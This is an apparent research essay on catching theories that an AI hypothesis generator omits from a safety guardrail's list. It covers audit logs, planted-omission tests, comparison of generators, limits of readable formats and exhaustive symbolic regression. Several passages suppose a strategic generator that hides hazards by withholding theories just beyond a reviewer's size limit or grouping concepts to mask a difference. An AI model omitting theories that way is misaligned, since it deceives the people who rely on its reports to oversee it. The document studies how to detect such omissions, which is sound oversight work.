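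*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap in training data, which contain few failed experiments and little of the practical knowledge that laboratory workers never write down. In one case it cites, chemists trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed syntheses, and the model then chose conditions for making new compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did. Theory C could easily depend on this kind of knowledge. A plant that tried a similar additive, found swollen seals and went back to its old supplier would have little reason to publish the result.

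### What a record of the search can reveal

A reviewer could ask for a record of the generator's work as well as its final list. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, software that keeps such a record for an AI research agent. The agent logs each hypothesis, along with the probability it assigns and its reasons. It can add entries later but can't delete or overwrite any.

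The software also enforces some rules. The agent can change a probability only by attaching evidence, and must certify that any computation or analysis behind it is sound. It can mark a hypothesis as supported at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted at 0.2 or less. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it marks the hypothesis as dormant and gives a reason.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours and why. In one run, the agent registered 16 hypotheses and either reached a verdict on each one or marked it dormant. An ordinary planning agent with the same language model used 83% of its steps for tests and never explicitly updated its beliefs. However, this comparison used only three runs of each agent.

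For the plant, the value of such a record would depend on how theory C went missing:

| What happened to theory C | What a reviewer could find |
|---|---|
| The generator registered C, then dropped it from the final list | C's entry, with the evidence and the reason for dropping it |
| The generator registered C but never tested it | An entry with no test results |
| The generator tested the seals without registering C | A test in the computer logs that matches no hypothesis |
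| The generator never thought of C | Nothing |
| The generator thought of C but neither registered nor tested it | Nothing |

The protocol helps most in the first case, because a reviewer can disagree with the decision to drop C. The third case shows why an operator should keep separate logs of the tests. In one run with a weaker language model, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

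The record's reliability also depends on how well the agent judges its own evidence. In the main experiments, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have been right about these hypotheses, or may not have tested them severely enough.

A recorded belief may not depend on the evidence beside it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers changed the data after an AI agent had answered a question, then checked whether the answer changed too. Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy on the original tasks, but only 41% when their answers also had to follow the evidence. The plant's operator could run a similar test by replacing the record of soft seals with a normal result. If the generator's belief in a theory about seals stayed the same, reviewers could not put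 much trust in its stated reasons.

### Removing a theory on purpose

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers notice omissions is to create some. In a planted-omission test, experts would first agree on a list that included an important theory such as C. The testers would remove that theory from half of the copies and give each reviewer one copy, without revealing which kind it was. They would then measure two rates:

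- **Detection:** how often reviewers name the missing theory when it is missing.
- **False alarms:** how often reviewers claim that an important theory is missing from a list that is intact.

A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because reviewers could score well by naming every hazard they can think of. The testers should also remove theories that a particular reviewer has overlooked before, because a strategic generator might do the same. The experts' list may be incomplete, in which case a reviewer's correct addition would count as a false alarm.

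Researchers have run several tests of this kind, mostly on AI reviewers. In an early one, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave language models an original document and an edited copy, and asked what had been removed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named passages. Reviewers of an AI's theories have a harder task because they have no original to compare against.

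Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, tested whether a system that writes theories of human judgement as programs could recover a missing theory. They removed one known theory from the generator's starting list, rather than from a reviewer's, and used it to simulate people's answers. One AI agent looked for patterns in the answers that the current best theory failed to reproduce, and another proposed new theories to explain them. The new theories consistently came closer to the missing one than the best of the other known theories did. This worked even for deliberately strange theories, such as one in which people judge coin flips to be more random when more of them are heads.

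But the theories that fill such a gap may be hard to review. In a study of real people's judgements of coin flips, the system's best theory had 17 parameters for the whole group and six more for each person. The most complex earlier theory had seven parameters in total.

There is less evidence about human reviewers. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians who reviewed the messages caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the false statements. None of these tests asked people to find a scientific theory that was missing from an AI's list.

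### Writing a list before reading the AI's

In the fault-tree experiments, people gave too little weight to causes missing from the diagram. Reviewers might counter this by listing the hazards they know about before they see the generator's theories. Because the list is finite, they can then check whether the theories include every hazard on it.

The closest evidence comes from AI systems that check other AIs' medical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of notes from the same consultation, one intact and one with a fact removed, altered or added. They tested eight designs in which a language model read the transcript and scored each note as a whole. The models ranked the faulty note below the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was altered or added, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where guessing would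 give 50%.

Results improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tested this as a series of separate checks and as instructions in a single prompt. The last two columns of the table apply if one note in ten has an omission.

| Method | Faulty notes flagged | Intact notes flagged | Chance that a flagged note has an omission | Chance that an unflagged note has one |
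|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the scored whole-note designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 12% | 9.8% |
| List first, separate checks | 24.6% | 2.7% | 50% | 7.9% |
| List first, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 40% | 7.0% |

Listing first makes a flag much more informative, but an unflagged note is only slightly safer than an unchecked one. The methods also failed when the researchers removed a fact from its main place in the note but left a full restatement elsewhere. A reviewer at the plant could make a similar mistake by ticking off seal damage because the introduction to the list mentions it, even though none of the theories includes it.

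These models had a transcript that contained every fact they needed to list. No document at the plant describes every hazard, so the reviewers' lists would be less complete. List-first review is still worth trying because it takes little effort and the generator can't influence a list that people write before seeing its theories. The operator should keep these lists, like the reviewers' decisions, out of the generator's training data.

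### Asking a second AI what is missing

A second AI seems a natural choice to look for missing theories because it knows about hazards in far more fields than any one reviewer. To test how well language models find missing items, Chen and colleagues used lists of words that fit a given meaning. They removed two correct words from some lists, added two wrong words to others, and asked the models to repair them.

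Two smaller models found 71% and 86% of the wrong words but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger model found 38% of the missing words but also added an average of 5.5 unsupported words to each list that was already complete. At the plant, a reviewer takes 23 minutes to read and check a theory with four claims, so 5.5 unsupported theories of that length would take about two hours.

GPT-5.1 did no better on an easier task, in which it could see all 15 candidate words and a simple rule, such as "the word must contain a double letter". It found 64% of the missing words but also added words to 54% of the lists that were already complete, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

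Stronger models have appeared since, and reasoning can help. When GPT-5.1 wrote such lists itself, time to reason raised its score from 0.67 to 0.98 out of 1, as it could apply the rule to one candidate at a time. Writing tests for computer programs has no such simple rule, and reasoning greatly improved Claude Opus 4.8's results on that task but did not help GPT-5.1. Looking for missing theories about an additive is more like writing those tests.

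A third AI used to filter the suggestions might reject very few of them. Bao and colleagues found that AI judges gave nearly all hypotheses fairly good ratings, even those that experts rated harshly.

Narrower questions would probably work better. The operator could ask the second AI what the additive does to each component on the parts list, one component at a time, and compare its answers with the theories. This would still miss effects on any component the list leaves out.

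### Comparing several generators

If two generators each miss theory C 20% of the time, and their misses are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they always miss it together, comparing them will never reveal the omission. The value of comparing generators therefore depends on how often they miss the same theories.

Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses based on recent papers, and estimated how many distinct ideas the answers contained. Ten answers from one model contained 2.9 distinct ideas in materials science and 2.6 in biology. Ten answers from ten different models contained 3.6 and 3.1, so nine more models added less than one idea in either field. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that, in open-ended writing across 13 languages, switching models produced more variety than asking the same model again, but the models'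 answers still resembled each other more than people's answers did.

These measurements may exaggerate the problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues whose method Bisht and colleagues followed. That study treated answers as convergent if their similarity score was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answers with different ideas also scored above 0.8, because they answered the same question. The original study's answers did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity was probably real.

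Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed hypotheses as diverse as those of human authors. But they, too, proposed null hypotheses less often than the human authors did. Generators can produce a wide variety of theories and still all omit the same kind, so an operator shouldn't treat variety as evidence that the generators omit different kinds.

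Asking each generator for several alternatives may help more than adding generators. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Most of the rarer comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Changing the prompt also reliably increased the measured diversity of answers.

Comparing lists from different generators is better suited to finding strategic omissions. A generator with different goals may report a theory that the first one withholds, and a reviewer can then ask why only one list included it. The operator should choose generators from different developers and keep them from seeing each other's lists. A list from the maintenance crew would also help, since it could include hazards missing from every model's list.

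## What theories a readable format cannot express

A format's expressiveness is the range of theories it can state. No generator, however honest or capable, can write down a theory outside the required format's range, so that theory is missing from every list. Comparing lists from several generators can therefore reveal a theory that only one of them left out, but not one that the format rules out.

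Restrictions that make theories easy to read also tend to limit what they can express. People disagree about how much this matters in practice, partly because they have different kinds of problems in mind.

### A rule that needs the word "not"

Suppose a plant's cooling water contains an acid and an alkali, which neutralise each other. Either one alone would soften the rubber seals. The plant has records from periods when it used both chemicals and periods when it used neither, and the seals stayed firm throughout. An AI agent proposes removing the alkali to save money.

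The operator requires every theory to be a rule about which chemicals soften the seals. A rule may use "and" and "or" but cannot use "not". Four rules fit the records perfectly, but the format can express only one of them.

| When the seals soften | Can the format express it? | Would they soften without the alkali? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Yes | No |
| When there is acid but not alkali | No | Yes |
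| When there is alkali but not acid | No | No |
| When there is exactly one of the two | No | Yes |

In this format, "never" gets all the probability, so the guardrail estimates zero risk and approves the change. If the format allowed "not", the four rules would share the probability. Even if each of the longer rules had only a tenth of the prior of "never", the two that predict softening would together have 0.2/1.3, or about 15%, well above the guardrail's 5% threshold.

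Adding a second generator would not help, because the format has no "not". Every rule written without "not" implies that removing a chemical can never cause softening, so nobody using the format could express the concern that it might. The format can express only six of the 16 possible rules for two chemicals, and 168 of the 65,536 for four.

More data would not fix this either. Suppose the operator tests the seals with neither chemical, with each one alone and with both. Each rule may be wrong 10% of the time, so no single result refutes it, and the format's six rules start with equal priors. After one round of four tests, the rule that either chemical softens the seals has a 69% probability. After three rounds its probability is above 99%, even though it has been wrong about the mixture every time. A reviewer might notice the repeated failure, but could not explain it within the format.

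Some widely used readable models have a similar limit. A generalised additive model calculates a separate contribution for each variable and adds them up. In the seal tests, neither chemical makes a difference on average, so the best additive model would predict a 50% chance of softening in all four conditions. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), these models lose accuracy on datasets dominated by interactions among many variables. They remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data (rows and columns), particularly when there isn't much of it.

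### Natural language, equations and programs

An operator could avoid the problem with "not" by choosing a richer format, but each option has its own drawbacks.

| Format | What it can express | Ambiguity | Listing and comparing theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Almost anything people can describe, though complex patterns may take a great many words | Often high | A computer can list sentences, but can't reliably tell which ones make sense or mean the same thing |
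| Restricted logic or equations | Only what the chosen symbols and rules allow | Low, if every symbol has a clear definition | Listing is simple up to a size limit, and comparison is often possible |
| General programs | Anything a computer can calculate | None in the calculation, though variable names can mislead | Listing is simple, but no method can always tell whether two programs do the same thing |

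Ambiguity can hide an omission. "The additive damages older seals" might refer to seals that have been in use for ten years or to a discontinued type of seal. Only the second reading covers an unused seal of the discontinued type. A reviewer could believe that the sentence covers this hazard while the estimator uses the first reading. Bengio and colleagues (2026) want the estimator to treat ambiguity as uncertainty instead of confidently choosing the wrong reading. They assume that enough data and computing power will achieve this, and suggest testing it with paraphrases and translations.

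Logical rules are much easier to compare. A program can tell whether two rules about the acid and the alkali are equivalent by checking just four cases. With 20 yes-or-no variables, it has to check about a million, which is still quick. This check would show a reviewer when ten differently worded theories are the same.

Programs are harder to compare. The 2026 design treats causal models as programs, and Bengio and colleagues say the system must learn which programs are equivalent. Some models also differ only in form, so no data could distinguish them. For example, one model might derive an object's mass in pounds from its mass in kilograms, while another does the reverse.

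A reviewer can follow a program only if it is fairly short. Nobody could review a million lines of code as a theory about a cooling system, even if the code is precise. But limiting a program's length removes much of what makes programs expressive.

Operators can combine formats, as in ZendoWorld, which pairs a sentence for the reader with a program version that settles any ambiguity. The reviewer then has to check that the two match, since the program could leave out a condition that the sentence includes.

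### How the Scientist AI papers keep the format open

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues set no limit on the length of theories but give longer ones a lower prior, which enough data can overcome. In the seal tests, the true rule fits each round of results nine times better than its closest rival. If it were ten bits longer than the rival, it would start out 1,024 times less probable but take the lead in the fourth round. If it were 100 bits longer, it would need 32 rounds. The format without "not" cannot express the rule, so the rule's prior is effectively zero and no amount of data can make it probable.

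In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one correct model of the world can be written in natural language, mathematics or code of unrestricted length. They support this with the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, and conclude that every known scientific model can be expressed this way. This is a good argument that the format is expressive enough, but it depends on unrestricted length, and a reviewer needs short theories.

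The 2025 paper gives a reason to expect short theories. Describing how something works is often much simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. The generator could therefore write a readable theory and leave the difficult calculations to the estimator.

For this reason, many of the estimator's answers would remain unreadable. Bengio and colleagues compare the estimator to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges a real stream by intuition and can't explain every step. The intuitive answer may also be more accurate than one worked out from the equations.

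Not every subject has rules as short as those of Go. In some fields, the best people have managed is to fit a machine-learning model to the data. As a last resort, the generator might then produce a theory that specifies a trained predictor, although the prior penalizes theories that long.

The prior's penalty on this last resort matters less as the amount of data grows. Suppose a predictor has 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each, making it about 16,000 bits longer than the best readable theory. If it typically assigns twice as much probability to each observation, it will overtake the readable theory after about 16,000 observations. A plant with 200 seal inspections would keep the readable theory, but a project with millions of medical images could soon end up with the last resort.

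In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator's internal representations could also contain beliefs that no statement in the system's language expresses. For example, the estimator might learn that a certain pattern of pump vibrations often comes before a seal failure, even though engineers have no name for the pattern. It could use the pattern in its probabilities, so the answer might be right, but a reviewer would find nothing about the pattern on the list of theories.

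Bengio and colleagues reply that their safety bound doesn't require every belief to be expressible. But the bound concerns coordinated errors and doesn't cover hazards that go unmentioned because the format can't express them.

### Hypotheses too long for anyone to read

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a scheme that relies even more heavily on readable hypotheses. Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version with an example about dog breeds.

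Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photos is standing on snow. A neural network might learn that a photo with a white lower half shows a husky, then fail on a husky standing on grass. People would find it more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Both hypotheses fit the labelled photos, so the scheme uses human judgement to choose between them:

1. The system searches for written instructions, z, that have the highest total score:

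   score(z) = log prior(z) + sum of log P(label | photo, z)

The prior is how plausible people find the instructions. The other term measures how well people who followed them would label the photos. AI models learn to imitate both judgements, so people don't have to assess every candidate. People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photos, and another model learns from those labels and labels the rest.

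This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with people supplying the prior and the likelihoods. The Scientist AI's prior depends on a theory's length, whereas people's prior could favour a long hypothesis if they found it plausible.

The theory z should capture everything a neural network could learn from the same data, which could make it too long for a person to read. If a network had a billion parameters and a single word could replace each one, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 23 years to finish the text.

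Barnes hopes that amplification or debate could help people use such a text. In amplification, AI assistants help a person with parts of a problem too large to handle alone. In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Either way, the person would see only the passages that an AI selected, so they could miss a warning about seals even if the text contained it. Debate offers some protection because the opposing AI has a reason to quote the warning if it can find it.

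Barnes considers length a smaller problem than knowledge that is hard to convey in words. People can probably be taught dog breeds more easily with examples than with descriptions. Diagrams might help there, because people are good at interpreting images, but it is much less clear how to help someone understand instructions about protein folding.

One alternative is to replace the text with a neural network and notes on what its parts do. For example, one neuron might detect dog ears. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photos. Written instructions would have to explain how to work out edges and shapes from individual pixels, but with an annotated network the person could check whether the parts for ears, tail and fluffy coat were active.

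The notes would have to be accurate. If someone labelled a snow detector as a husky detector, the network would still do well on the original photos, but a careful reader could object that ears, tail and coat contributed nothing to its output. An incomplete note would be harder to catch. For example, a neuron that detects both ears and snow might be labelled "dog ears", which is accurate but omits the snow. Barnes presents the scheme as a research proposal and says it isn't clear what kind of notes would let people access everything the network has learned.

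### Rudin's case for readable models

The limits of readable formats might rarely matter if readable models were usually as accurate as unreadable ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that accuracy and readability often don't conflict. The argument is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages and criminal records, where Rudin says simple methods often do about as well as black boxes (models whose workings people can't follow or aren't allowed to see).

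One of Rudin's main examples is predicting whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in the US justice system, requires more than 130 factors. A machine-learning algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for just three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone else with more than three prior offences

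The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. But this is weak evidence about what a readable format can express, because COMPAS is secret rather than especially complicated. Rudin points out that people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. Comparisons with complex models are better evidence, and they also support Rudin. According to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020), earlier research found no clear gain in accuracy from black boxes in predicting reoffending.

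Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. Algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. After they reprocessed the data, their most accurate models were simple. Readability can therefore help people discover what a model lacks, if they can change the data and the features.

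*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) gives a reason why accurate readable models might be common. Many different methods were equally accurate, which suggests that many models fit the data about equally well, and some of these may be readable. But readable ones are hard to find. Standard methods for building transparent models were less accurate than the other methods.

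Equal accuracy is weaker evidence about omission. Two models can agree on nearly every past case and disagree about the one that matters. CORELS, for example, looks for the rule list with the lowest value of:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Suppose a hazard to the seals accounts for 0.5% of cases. CORELS would leave out a separate rule for it, even if that rule predicted all of those cases correctly. More data would not change this, because the hazard would still account for 0.5% of cases. The Scientist AI's length penalty, by contrast, does not grow with the amount of data, so enough data can outweigh it.

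More recent results are mixed. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real tabular datasets, comparing them with each other but not with black boxes. For predicting quantities, the best were usually explainable boosting machines, a kind of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for an equation. The characteristics of a dataset helped to predict how well each method would do.

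For yes-or-no predictions, Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of methods, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would work best. This is a problem for an operator who has to choose a readable format before seeing any theories. Some readable format may suit the plant's data, but the operator might require a different one.

*XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that uses a sparse autoencoder to separate its internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The network was more accurate than ordinary readable models on nearly all the datasets tested, so those models were probably missing something. It matched all the standard black boxes on two datasets and fell slightly short of the best of them on another. This is encouraging for readability, but interpreting a network's features is harder than reading three rules.

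Rudin's argument is weaker for data other than tables of meaningful features. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but believes that developers can build some forms of readability into vision models without losing accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues instead that models that are readable by design cannot solve many interesting real-world problems. The plant's maintenance records are probably closer to Rudin's examples than to images or genomes, so a readable model is worth trying there first.

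### Who chooses the basic concepts

Rudin's condition about meaningful features leaves people to choose those features. CORELS could find its three rules only because somebody had already decided to record age and prior offences. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, argue that formulating a problem in the right concepts is the hardest part of science, and that people have usually done this before an AI system starts work.

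One of their examples is STAHLp, a program that rediscovered the role of oxygen. It started with two premises. The first was that mercury consisted of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a substance that metals supposedly lost when heated. The second was that calx of mercury consisted of mercury and a colourless gas. Together these imply that calx of mercury contains itself. The program resolved this by adding the gas to the first premise, so that mercury combined with it to form the calx.

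This worked because the program's notation already allowed a gas to be an ingredient of a solid. Most chemists in continental Europe before Antoine Lavoisier thought substances were mixtures of earth, water and sometimes fire, and that air did not enter into chemical combinations. They believed lead lost something when heated, so they struggled to explain why it gained weight. Lavoisier changed the concepts by including air in chemistry and measuring gases as well as solids and liquids. A generator restricted to the older concepts could have written many clear theories about lead, but not the correct one.

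The same thing could happen at the plant. Suppose the older joints contain a different kind of rubber, but the vocabulary for theories has only the word "seal" and can't specify a joint's age or material. The generator then can't express theory C, that the additive attacks the seals in older joints. If a tenth of the joints are old and the additive ruins 60% of their seals, the closest available theory is that it ruins 6% of all seals at random. This theory gives the right average for the whole plant, but it underestimates the damage by a factor of ten in a cooling circuit with only old joints.

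If the operator fixes the vocabulary in advance, the generator can't choose concepts that hide a hazard, but it also can't express any theory that needs a new concept. If the generator can invent its own concepts, it can express more theories, but it might group the old and new seals together as "rubber parts" and hide the difference between them. The Scientist AI's theories are meant to introduce new abstractions, and the 2025 paper leaves open which language the system should use to describe them.

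The choice of language also affects each theory's prior probability. A language with a symbol for "exactly one of" can state the rule about the acid and the alkali briefly. A language with only "and", "or" and "not" must state it as "acid and not alkali, or alkali and not acid". The second version is longer, so it gets a lower prior, although both make the same predictions.

A reasonable compromise is to let the generator add concepts defined by things people can measure. For example, it could define an "old joint" as one installed before 2005, and a reviewer could check that definition against the plant's records. This would not help with concepts that depend on something nobody measures yet. Chemists before Lavoisier did not routinely measure the air around their experiments, so a generator would have found little in their records to build the idea of oxygen from.

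## Checking for omissions by listing every theory a grammar allows

A fixed vocabulary limits what a generator can express, but it also allows a check for omissions. A grammar is a finite set of symbols and rules that determines which expressions count as theories, so it also determines which theories exist up to a given size. A simple program, separate from the generator, could list them all, score each one against the data and report any good theory the generator left out.

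In the example with acid and alkali in the cooling water, four rules fit the plant's records. Suppose the grammar allows "not", but the generator lists only the rule that the seals never soften. The program would find the other three almost instantly, including the two that predict damage once the alkali is gone. Nobody at the plant would have to suspect the generator or think of the missing rules.

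Nobody has to read the theories either, as long as they are in a format that a program can list and score.

### Exhaustive Symbolic Regression

Astrophysicists have developed the idea furthest. They often use symbolic regression to find equations that fit their data. Most programs for this search partly at random, so they can miss a good equation without anyone knowing. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, went through every equation up to a size limit instead. Their method has five steps:

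1. Build every possible tree. An equation can be drawn as a tree in which each symbol is a node, so θ₀ + θ₁x has five nodes: a plus sign, a multiplication sign, two adjustable parameters and the variable x. A node can have two inputs, one or none. For trees with four nodes there are 81 ways to assign these numbers, but only four of them produce a complete tree.
2. Fill the nodes with symbols. The grammar had the variable, parameters, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers and "one divided by". Up to ten nodes, this gave 5.2 million valid expressions.
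3. Find the duplicates. For example, θ₀x and x/θ₀ describe the same set of lines, because θ₀ can take any value. Only 134,234 expressions were really different.
4. Fit the parameters. For each expression, an optimiser looks for the values that make the data most probable. It starts from up to 30 random points to reduce the risk of settling on a poor answer.
5. Rank the results by description length, which is the amount of information needed to state the equation and then the data with its help.

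The description length is:

L = −log ℒ(θ̂) + k log n − (p/2) log 3 + Σ log cⱼ + Σ [½ log Iᵢᵢ + log |θ̂ᵢ|]

The first term measures how badly the equation fits, where ℒ(θ̂) is the probability of the data at the best parameter values. The second is the length needed to write down k nodes using n distinct symbols. The other terms are the length needed to state the numbers. The p parameters have best values θ̂ᵢ, and Iᵢᵢ measures how quickly the fit gets worse as a parameter moves away from its best value, so parameters that need great precision need longer descriptions. The cⱼ are whole numbers that appear when the program simplifies an expression.

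A lower total is better. Totals are in nats because the logarithms are natural, and a total one nat lower makes an equation about 2.7 times as probable. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, explains that this ranking approximates Bayes' rule with a prior that favours short equations. The program can therefore weigh theories much as the Scientist AI's estimator is meant to.

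### Forty rivals to a standard equation

Bartlett and colleagues tested the method on the expansion of the universe. In the standard account, the Friedmann equation, the square of the expansion rate equals θ₀ + θ₁x³, where x is one plus the redshift. Redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched the light from a distant object. They used two data sets, one of 32 measurements based on the ages of galaxies and one of 1,590 exploding stars.

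Of the 5.2 million expressions, 38 beat the standard equation on the galaxy data and 36 beat it on the exploding stars. The table compares the standard equation with the expression that did best on the galaxy data. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Cost in nats | Winner: θ₀x² | Standard: θ₀ + θ₁x³ |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit to the data | 8.36 | 7.28 |
| Structure of the equation | 5.49 | 12.48 |
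| Parameter values | 2.53 | 3.76 |
| **Description length** | **16.39** | **23.51** |

The winner has five nodes and three distinct symbols, so its structure takes 5 × log 3, or 5.49 nats, to write down. The standard equation fits the data better but takes more nats to write down. The difference of 7.12 nats between their scores makes the winner about 1,240 times as probable by this measure.

This doesn't mean the standard equation is wrong. Nearly all of the 150 best equations look the same at redshifts below about 1, where most of the data are. Bartlett and colleagues also simulated a universe in which the standard equation is true, and found that at current precision it would take about 1,000 galaxy measurements for that equation to rank first.

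A guardrail needs to show which theories the data leave open, and the list is better at this than at picking the true one. But reviewers can't conclude that a generator hid something just because a shorter equation outranked its own.

### What a full list reveals about a search

*The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing the proposal. It compares a complete list of equations with the output of genetic programming, a common search method that repeatedly recombines and alters its best equations so far. One of the datasets describes water flow through rough pipes.

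The complete list had 1,083,803 different equations of up to 12 nodes. The best of them had a mean squared error of 0.00146 on the pipe data. In 50 runs of up to 25,000 equations each, genetic programming never found it. Its lowest error was 0.00201, and the average run ended at 0.00539. A more advanced program, Operon, got to 0.00168 but also missed the best equation. One reason was that only 10% to 20% of the equations a run tried were really different.

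These omissions were unintentional, and nobody could have been sure of them without the full list. Bartlett and colleagues got a similar result with 100,000 points from a bell curve. Their method recovered the exact formula, which needs only seven nodes, while four other programs missed it. They suggest that people shouldn't trust a search's results for longer equations if it can't find the best short ones.

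An operator could run this test on small problems even if the theory generator's real work involves theories too long to list. The test would show how well the generator searches, but it would be much weaker evidence of honesty, because a generator with a goal could report every short theory and leave out only long ones.

### How quickly the list grows

Suppose a grammar has only one variable, one constant, addition and multiplication. An expression with n operators has n + 1 places for the variable or the constant. Each operator and each place has two options, so the number of expressions is the number of tree shapes × 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁺¹.

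| Operators | Tree shapes | Expressions, including duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 5 | 640 |
| 5 | 42 | 86,016 |
| 10 | 16,796 | 35 billion |
| 20 | 6.6 billion | 1.4 × 10²² |

At ten operators, adding one more makes the list about 14 times as long, so a computer a thousand times faster would get only two or three operators further.

Removing duplicates shortens the list, but it still grows exponentially. In the study by Kronberger and colleagues, going from 10 to 12 nodes raised the number of different equations from 80,407 to 1,083,803. Listing them took one processor core five to ten hours, and fitting them to one of the datasets took about five days on 320 cores. At that growth rate, fitting every equation of up to 20 nodes would take the same 320 cores about 450 years.

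Desmond puts the usual limit at ten nodes and expects a rewritten version to reach about 13. Reaching ten takes around 200 hours of processor time. Many scientific equations are longer. According to *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026), the longest formula in a widely used set of physics equations has 40 nodes, and there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to fill in the symbols on that formula's tree.

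Ordinary language allows far too many theories to list. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence.

The theories short enough for a program to list are also the ones an honest search is least likely to miss. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) tested several search programs on 1,000 hidden formulas. The best, PySR, recovered 29%. On a set of physics equations, it found nearly all of those with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. Listing therefore helps least with innocent omissions among long theories, where they are most common. Strategic omissions need not follow this pattern, since a generator trying to steer answers has as much reason to hide a short theory as a long one.

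### What the check guarantees

If a theory can be written in the grammar within the size limit, and the program finds the best values for its parameters, the theory is on the list with the correct score under the scoring rule. This guarantee is strong because it doesn't depend on the generator's skill or honesty, but a theory can still be omitted in four ways.

The first is the grammar. Bartlett and colleagues used equations with a single variable. Even a complete list of equations relating seal damage to the amount of additive would omit theory C, which also depends on the age of the joint. As with the rows on the parts list, people rather than the generator should choose the variables, preferably before the generator is given the question.

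The list can also omit a theory that is slightly over the size limit, which often depends on how much computing power is available. *The functional form of galaxy and halo luminosity and mass functions* (2026), for example, describes raising the limit until the calculations took too much computing. Bartlett and colleagues offer a way to tell whether the limit is high enough. In both of their datasets, the best description length fell until the equations had five nodes and then rose, which suggests that longer equations would not do better.

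But a theory can affect the answer without having the highest weight. In the original cooling-system example, theory C had a quarter of theory A's weight, putting it only 1.4 nats behind. If C needed 12 nodes and the limit was ten, the list would miss C, yet the best description length could follow the same reassuring pattern. A generator that knew the limit could also report every theory within it and withhold only longer ones.

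Parameter fitting can fail even for very simple theories. When Bartlett and colleagues fitted a constant expansion rate to the data on exploding stars, the optimiser never converged on a value for the theory's only parameter. This did no harm because a constant rate fits very badly anyway, but the same failure could hide a good theory. Suppose theory C says that seals fail above a certain concentration of additive. If the optimiser never tries the right concentration, C gets a bad score, and it looks as though the program tested C properly and ruled it out.

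Programs may also restrict the parameters or discard candidates early to save time. In *Is Dark Energy Dynamical?*, Mouta, Sousa-Neto and Alcaniz (2026) listed 361,432 expressions for how the density of dark energy, which is thought to drive the universe's accelerating expansion, might change over time. A constant density ranked first. Before fitting, they tried five random sets of parameter values for each expression and kept it only if at least one set gave physically reasonable results. About half of the expressions failed, and some of those might have passed with other values. They also limited the parameters to between −5 and 5. In 31 of the 150 best results, including the runner-up, at least one parameter ended up at a limit. They therefore describe their ranking as conditional on these choices.

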